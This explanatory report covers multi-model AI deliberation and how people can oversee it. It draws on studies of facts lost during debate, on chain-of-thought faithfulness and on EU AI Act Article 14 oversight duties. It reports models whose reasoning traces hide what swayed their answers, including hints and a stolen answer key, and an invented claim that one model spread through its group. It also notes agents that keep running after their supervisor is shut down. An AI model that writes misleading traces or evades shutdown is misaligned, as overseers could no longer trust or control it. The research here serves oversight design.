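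Wan and colleagues tested whether discussion led to wrong conclusions, using disputes on which people had agreed almost unanimously and which a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After discussion, the majority verdict was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. The researchers attribute the errors to lost facts, but the models also began with assigned opinions, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Because the single model had judged every case correctly, discussion could lower the score but not raise it.

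Keeping the models in disagreement did not help much. When the researchers told the models to be stubborn, opinions stayed more varied, but about as many facts disappeared. A mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, close to the 56% average for groups that each used only one of these models.

The first posts contained practically all of the facts, including those missing from the last posts. A system that stores the first answers could therefore list the critical facts that its final answer leaves out. At the rates in the table, the list for a news story would have two to six entries, short enough for a reviewer to read. Reviewers need such a list because people often overlook omissions. A model would have to compile it, as GPT-5 did here, and could miss some facts or include trivial ones.

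### How a split vote becomes unanimous

Discussion also removes visible disagreement. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of three models for up to twelve rounds. Among groups that disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the twelfth round if the models debated, compared with about 36% if each model reconsidered its answer alone. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the group settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

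A unanimous vote after a debate may be little more than the original two-to-one vote. When three independent models that are each right 70% of the time agree in their first answers, they are right 93% of the time. If discussion then turns every split vote into agreement with the first majority, every question ends in a unanimous answer, but only 78% of those answers are right. A reviewer who saw only the last vote could not tell whether the models had agreed from the start, which would make the answer 93% likely to be right, or had first split two to one, which would make it 70% likely.

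Of course, the third model may have changed its answer for a good reason, as model C did when it found the clinic's contract. A reviewer can judge this only by seeing what changed along with the vote. Suppose that model B's first answer in the refrigerator case had also contained a warning about temperature:

| Model | First answer | Last answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The €4,000 refrigerator is cheaper | The €4,900 refrigerator is cheaper and suitable |
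| B | The €4,900 refrigerator is cheaper, but keeps vaccines cold only in rooms below 25 °C | The €4,900 refrigerator is cheaper and suitable |
| C | The €4,000 refrigerator is cheaper | The €4,900 refrigerator is cheaper and suitable |

If the clinic's storeroom reaches 30 °C in summer, the most important sentence in the discussion is the warning in B's first answer. No model refuted it, but the models stopped mentioning it when the discussion turned to the price of electricity, and the last column looks like a solid consensus.

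### Facts that only one model has

In that example, B at least stated its warning. Psychologists have long studied groups in which decisive facts never come up. They use tasks called hidden profiles, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option and only the facts that individual members hold show which option is right. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of these studies, in which human groups spent much more time on shared facts than on unique ones and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

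Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give models an evacuation to plan. Every model is told that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies; that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers; and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One model is also told that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third is told that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. None of these facts seems decisive alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

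Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports how the company's own models do on such tasks. Four copies of a model discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Over 400 runs per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. One model with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Four models voting at random would have given the better option a majority 31% of the time, so groups of most of these models did about as well as if they had guessed.

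Anthropic compares this with the failures of human groups, where members either never mention a fact only they know or do not press it once a consensus has formed. A reviewer can find the fact in the transcript if a model mentioned it and the others ignored it, but not if no model mentioned it. Anthropic does not report how often each happened.

The results of Li and colleagues suggest that models often fail to mention what they know. Their 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, chose correctly in 30.1% of cases when working in groups and in 80.7% when a single model had all the facts. When the researchers made every model state all its facts in the first round on 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models could use the facts once they had them. GPT-4.1 started so low partly because the researchers had kept only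 those machine-written tasks that it failed without the missing facts.

Adding a model that summarised each round was less effective, with accuracy of 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, since a summary can only repeat what the models have already said. Accuracy was 80.0% and 72.7%, respectively, under a simple rule that required each model, in each of two rounds, to state one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. With four models, this rule would also give the reviewer a manageable record of at most 16 facts and 8 objections.

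A hidden profile arises when each model does its own research, as in Microsoft's Council, or when only one opens a document, as C did with the clinic's contract. In such systems, the display should include each model's findings, taken directly from its searches, as well as its comments on them. Models that all receive the same documents do not start with a hidden profile.

Telling models to give more weight to a lone dissenter is risky, because the dissenter may be wrong or dishonest. Wan and colleagues gave one model in a group of GPT-4.1 models an invented claim about a news story. The claim ended up in 58.9% of the final answers, although GPT-4.1 recognised every such claim as false when it had the whole article. A reviewer also can't tell whether to trust a minority view without checking the fact behind it.

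### Influences that a model does not mention

Even if every fact comes up, a model's reasoning trace may not show which of them settled its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it matches what actually produced the answer, and they usually test this with a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C.
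3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to that option, since the hint evidently influenced them.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints in the prompt changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

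More recent models do better on average, though the results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. A hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace included an acknowledgment of the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale.

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
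| --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this option as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this option | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least often in their traces are the most relevant to multi-model deliberation, where models see their own earlier answers and each other's opinions. A model could adopt another's answer because it sounds authoritative, then write a trace that reads like independent reasoning.

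The percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same traces gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its score in 2025. Young thinks more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement explain part of the difference.

A reviewer who sees only the models' answers learns much less. In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. The summaries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show in place of traces could also omit the hint. Young's experiment did not cover these companies' closed models, which most council products use.

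Influences that come through a tool, such as a web search or an email archive, may be harder still to trace. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 15 open-weight models were given information about a user's leanings and then asked for a view on, for example, a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. All 15 were less likely to write that they were adapting their answer to the user when the information came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. They were also less likely to write this when they had to infer the user's leaning from raw material, such as emails, than when they read a plain description of it.

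This does not prove that the traces hid anything. Each question had two sides, and only about half the answers matched the user's leaning, so some may have matched by chance. In practice, the traces gave little help in detecting the influence. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna pick out the answers that followed the user's leaning, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 with the trace and at most 0.02 lower without it. For information from tools, the difference could have been due to chance.

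*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises other research in which a simple classifier read a model's internal activity before the model had written any of its trace. The classifier predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a second model that read the whole trace. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs to write out its steps to reach the answer. For the refrigerators, this would mean that a reviewer can trust the account of a long calculation more than the stated reason for choosing 30 cents over 20, though the price itself is easier to check.

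### Keeping first answers and minority reports

The simplest remedy for lost facts is to store each model's first answer, written before reading the others', and let the reviewer open it beside the last one. A program can do this without having a model rewrite anything. Karpathy's LLM Council already shows the models' first answers in tabs.

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) goes further with a system called Deliberative Collective Intelligence. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash defines the problem, a second looks for options, a third challenges them, and a fourth combines the results. The copies write down their first views separately, then exchange contributions labelled by type, such as proposal, challenge or evidence. Every run must end with a record of the chosen option, the unresolved objections, a minority report with the dissenters' reasons and confidence, and the conditions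 for reopening the decision. In the clinic's case, the minority report would give model A's reason for preferring the €4,000 refrigerator, and the decision might be reopened if the price of electricity falls below 25 cents.

Prakash tested the system on 45 tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring the results from 1 to 10.

| System | All 45 tasks | 5 hidden-profile tasks | 5 routine tasks | Tokens per task |
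| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberative Collective Intelligence | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Free debate between four models | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |
| One model | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, the system beat free debate by 0.95 points (95% interval 0.41 to 1.54). But a single model scored higher overall at about 1/62 of the cost. The system beat the single model only on the five hidden-profile tasks, by 0.31 points.

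The scores measure the quality of the text. They don't measure whether a minority report helps a person reject a wrong answer, and some of the other figures give reason to doubt that it does. The system wrote a minority report in 98% of runs, including nearly all the routine decisions, so a reviewer can't treat the presence of one as a warning. A single model also listed more objections per task than the system did (7.3 compared with 3.8) and more risks (10.5 compared with 4.3), so a reviewer who only wants a list of doubts could get a longer one by asking one model. A minority report can add a record of which objections remained after the discussion and why, if it states them in a form the reviewer can check.

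Requiring a reason for every claim may help the visible discussion show what decided the answer. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that after an ordinary debate, some models gave an answer with no reasoning steps at all, which suggests that they had gone along with the others. This stopped when the models had to name a ground for each claim. A named ground can still be false, but the reviewer can look it up.

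### Taking a contribution away

A more direct way to find out what decided an answer is to reverse the hint test by removing something and seeing whether the answer changes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes this for public consultations, where a model combines the views of hundreds of people into one statement. A program would split the statement into clauses and find the contributions most similar to each one. It would then remove a likely source, have the model write the statement again, and measure how much the clause changed. If the similarity and removal tests both pointed to the same person, the display could name that person as the probable source.

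Resemblance alone can mislead, because two people may say similar things when only one of them influenced the text. Zaghouani estimates that removal tests would add 50% to 60% to the cost of tracing clauses by resemblance, but has not yet built or tested the system.

The same method would suit a council of models. For the clinic, a program could have the synthesiser write its recommendation ten times from all three models' answers, and ten times more with one model's answer removed. Suppose the results were as follows:

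| Synthesiser's input | Recommends the €4,900 refrigerator |
| --- | --- |
| All three answers | 10 of 10 times |
| Without model A | 10 of 10 times |
| Without model B | 9 of 10 times |
| Without model C | 3 of 10 times |

C's answer, which quotes the contract, evidently decided the outcome, so a reviewer with time for only one check should read the contract. The repetitions are necessary because a model may write different things from the same input, and the single change after removing B could easily be chance.

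The test can miss a decisive fact that two models share. If B had also quoted the contract, removing B or C alone would not have changed the final answer, so the program should also remove the fact from every answer that contains it. If the other models had already changed their answers because of what C found, the program would have to rerun the discussion from that point, which takes far more computation than rewriting the final answer.

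Removing every contribution would show whether the discussion affected the answer. Wan and colleagues found that the majority in a group gave the same verdict as a single copy of the model in 59% to 76% of cases, and concluded that groups return to the model's own leanings. But the single copy had read the full case, so the verdicts may have matched because both were based on the same facts. If the synthesiser still recommended the €4,900 refrigerator without the three answers or the contract, the reviewer would know that the recommendation did not depend on the discussion.

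## What European law and official guidance expect of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require organisations to have people who can oversee AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some of these systems are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are meant for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to credit. The list includes choosing between job applicants but not comparing refrigerators, even if the same three models are used for both. A clinic can therefore decide for itself how closely to review a refrigerator recommendation.

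The rules do not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, an amendment moved the starting date for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, classify a system by what it is for, so adding a human reviewer does not take it out of the high-risk class. The company that develops the system, which the Act calls the provider, may claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. The human's role can help show that the task is narrow, but merely requiring human involvement is not enough. The draft also treats linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about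 a person. An employer's three models and their synthesiser would therefore count as a single high-risk system, even if one of them only summarised CVs.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the amended Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five abilities that the system must give an overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It does not mention transcripts, reasoning traces or models that debate, so the right-hand column of the table is an interpretation and has no legal force. Suppose three models have discussed two job applicants and recommended one.

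| What the overseer must be able to do | What the reviewer of the recommendation would need (interpretation) |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | How often its answers have been right in similar cases, where it tends to fail, and a notice if a model or a search failed during this run |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Whether the models answered independently, and how often they have been unanimous and wrong |
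| Interpret the output correctly | The main reasons with their evidence, the meaning of any vote or confidence score, and objections that no model answered |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The applications themselves, a way to record a different decision, and a list of anything the system has already done |
| Intervene in its operation, or stop it | Which models are still running, what they are doing, and a control that stops all of them |

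A full transcript of the discussion would mainly help the reviewer interpret the output. The reviewer can't use it to determine how reliable the system is, because measuring an error rate takes many cases with known answers. It is also a poor basis for overriding the recommendation, because a reviewer who has read 20 pages of argument about two applicants, but neither application, can only choose between the models' opinions.

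The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is the easiest to meet formally. A provider could put a warning at the top of the screen that people tend to trust computers too much. With several models, a more specific warning would be more useful, because agreement between models can mislead people, as it did in the used-car experiment. The display could show this warning beside a unanimous vote for one applicant: "All three models read the same summary of the CVs, so they may share its mistakes."

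AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, goes further than the Act in a non-binding guide to Article 14, where it writes that people must be able to interpret a system's reasoning mechanisms as well as its results. Showing the reviewer every model's complete reasoning trace may not reveal those mechanisms, because traces do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. In December 2025, AESIA noted that a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development. Such standards may eventually give designers more definite instructions.

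Stopping several models is harder than stopping one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a failure in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running. In the hiring example, the synthesiser might stop while another model goes on sending rejection emails. Reid and colleagues recommend passing a shutdown signal from the supervising agent to all the others, and giving each agent a time limit in case the signal fails.

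Article 14 prescribes a review procedure for one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The Act does not specify how many reviewers are needed for hiring.

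### Information, time, authority and competence

A good display is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has published more detailed advice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains why oversight often fails, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) lets EU institutions assess their own arrangements. Neither document interprets the law, and a completed checklist does not prove compliance.

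The EDPS asks for a plain-language summary of the system's logic or of the reasons for each decision, and for evidence that links every decision to its grounds. It does not ask for everything the system produced. The 2025 report warns against giving reviewers too much information and against simplifying so far that they cannot evaluate the decision. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

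The checklist also calls for a confidence score with each output. For a panel of language models, these scores could mislead reviewers unless somebody has checked them against actual outcomes.

The checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during reviews, and breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions. A quota limits how much a display can usefully contain. A 12,000-word transcript takes about 50 minutes to read, so a reviewer could read seven in six hours. If the employer expects 40 decisions in that time, each gets nine minutes, and a display that takes longer to read will go partly unread. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each item, how many they approve per hour and how often they override the system. If the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important work or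 add reviewers.

A reviewer's authority depends on working conditions as well as formal permission to reject a result. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. According to the EDPS, advisers could officially change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Under the checklist, organisations should write the power to override into the job description and let reviewers halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault.

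A competent reviewer needs to know the subject as well as the system. The EDPS recommends training with real examples of the system's failures, and regular tests in which people decide without its help. It also suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before they see the system's, if time allows. The Arizona results suggest that deciding first would especially suit experts.

High-stakes decisions should have more than one reviewer. The second can check the first reviewer's decision, or each can decide without knowing what the other thinks. The EDPS notes that separate decisions reduce the influence of the first judgement. Two reviewers who read the same synthesis could still make the same mistake. Giving the first reviewer the synthesis and the second only the case file could reduce that risk.

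### Overseers who knew about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct a biased AI when they know about its bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each spent five minutes adding up numbers, to represent doing a job. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

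The researchers trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" kind used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality and was somewhat less accurate in the researchers' tests, at 84.5% compared with about 91% or 92%.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some had no AI. The others saw the AI's grade for each trait of each applicant, an overall grade for each applicant, and a list of the traits the AI favoured. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had worked or how much that applicant had repaid.

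| Group | People | Bias by gender | Bias by nationality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 460 | Against men | Against Italians |
| Fair AI | 474 | None found | Not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Against women | Against Italians |

People were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the generic AI influenced people enough to turn a bias against men into one against women.

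This is strong evidence that telling people about a bias does not make them correct it, but weaker evidence that they can't correct it. The professionals earned money for picking applicants who performed well, and nothing for treating applicants fairly. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

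The display had shown these people exactly where the bias was, but they had no rule for dealing with it. An employer could tell reviewers to ignore the grades for gender and nationality, and the software could recalculate the overall grade without them. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the study, similarly recommends clear guidelines on overriding, continuous monitoring of results, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data could show reviewers that they reject women more often than men, which no single case could show, however much of the models' reasoning they read.

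### Control that depends on reasons

Article 14 is largely about what a person can do to a system, such as override or stop it. An influential philosophical account, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, defines control differently. They wrote about autonomous weapons, whose critics feared a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody is responsible for it. Their account has two conditions, which *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, quotes in full:

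- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to the proper moral understanding of at least one person who designs it or interacts with it.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends more on how much a system's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons and goals than on who operates the controls. A reviewer could therefore have a working stop button and still lack meaningful control of a hiring system whose recommendations ignored the reasons that ought to matter.

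A full transcript can't satisfy the tracking condition by itself, because it records only one run. The models may write at length about fairness and still recommend the man because he is a man. To find out, a tester would have to change the reasons and see whether the recommendation changes. It should stay the same if the applicants' genders are swapped, but removing a licence the job requires should reverse it. Each version would need several runs. For the clinic's refrigerators, the tester could add that the storeroom reaches 30 °C in summer and see whether the models still recommend one that works only below 25 °C.

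Tracing concerns a person's understanding, so a transcript that nobody understands does not satisfy it either. One reviewer may gain that understanding by reading the transcript, while another might get it from one page with the main reasons, the evidence and the system's known failures. The person could also be a designer who understands what the system does and what harm it could cause. Tracing therefore does not require every reviewer to read every discussion. A large volume of discussion also makes understanding harder. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that involving a human guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

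The account doesn't specify whose reasons the system should follow. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals put their company's interests before fairness, so a system that responded perfectly to their reasons might do the same. Someone has to decide which principles apply before anyone can test whether the system follows them. A reviewer may be able to see which principles appear in a transcript, but can't tell from it which ones the models should have used.

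### Criticisms of oversight duties

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people often can't provide the oversight that policies demand of them. Such policies can then legitimise flawed systems, because an official can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm. The EDPS shares this worry and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers assumed doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

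Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it still requires the system itself to be sound. Article 14's oversight requirement is one of several, and it is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the others. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't escape those other requirements by adding a reviewer. The EDPS checklist is stricter. It advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, until somebody has dealt with the risks.

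This reply is convincing only if somebody checks that the reviewers catch errors. The legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed rules, summarised by the EDPS, that would help. Organisations would have to justify their need for the system in a report and publish the results of tests of their human oversight. A company that wanted to rely on a reviewer would then have to show how many wrong answers the reviewer stops.

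A second criticism, made by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, is that Article 14 requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. Deployers control many of its causes, such as heavy workloads, poor training and lack of accountability, but the Act's rule for deployers does not mention the bias. They argue there is a considerable risk that providers will simply notify people that the bias exists. An employer could then display the notice without reducing a workload that contributes to the bias.

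The duty would also be hard to enforce. One wrong decision can't prove that a reviewer relied too much on the AI, since careful people make mistakes too. For many decisions, nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that considers hiring results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the process fair. A court would probably have to rely on psychologists, who could examine evidence such as the time stamps of decisions.

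Laux and Ruschemeier also supply some of the best arguments on the other side. Researchers do not yet fully understand what causes or prevents automation bias in high-risk uses, so a general duty may be wiser than a detailed one. Measures against the bias can also make people reject good advice. The Joint Research Centre's results support this concern, since the professionals followed the AI less often than they should have. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice nobody absorbs should not satisfy it, and that deployers also have a duty to raise awareness. They want technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. Until courts or standards bodies adopt their reading of Article 14, a provider could still argue that a notice is enough.

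An organisation that meets the AI Act's requirements may still fall short of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court considered whether a lender's decision had depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could count as automated even if the overseer had learned about automation bias. An employer's decisions may also count as automated if its reviewers approve nearly every recommendation.

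### Testing the reviewers

How often reviewers agree with a system is not a good measure of how well they oversee it. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS sees this as a reason to ask whether officers were really exercising their own judgement. But if p is the share of answers that are right, the share that reviewers accept is

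p × H + (1 − p) × F

If a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 95% of its answers, and so does a reviewer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts 95% of each.

Planting errors can help tell these reviewers apart. Airports already do this by inserting fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage and telling screeners immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS checklist recommends similar exercises, provided they harm nobody, along with regular checks of a sample of decision logs. Reid and colleagues also suggest having people re-examine past cases with plenty of time, then comparing their findings with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. The test must include enough planted errors, because if a reviewer accepts 8 of 20, F could easily be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

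Reid and colleagues propose another test for systems with several models, to check whether reviewers understand the record. The organisation regularly picks some finished runs and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why, what evidence the models used and where a person could have intervened. It then measures how accurate the reconstruction was, how long it took, which handoffs between models the reviewer missed and how confident the reviewer was.

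An employer could use the test to decide what to show reviewers. For each sampled hiring run, someone with ample time would write the correct account from the logs and the applications. One group of reviewers would then get the full transcript, and another a page with the models' first answers, their changes of mind, the evidence and the unanswered objections. If the second group reconstructed the runs as accurately in a quarter of the time, the transcript could stay behind a link. Because a person can follow every step of a discussion and still approve a bad answer, the sample should include recommendations already known to be wrong, and reviewers should accept or reject each recommendation before reconstructing the run.
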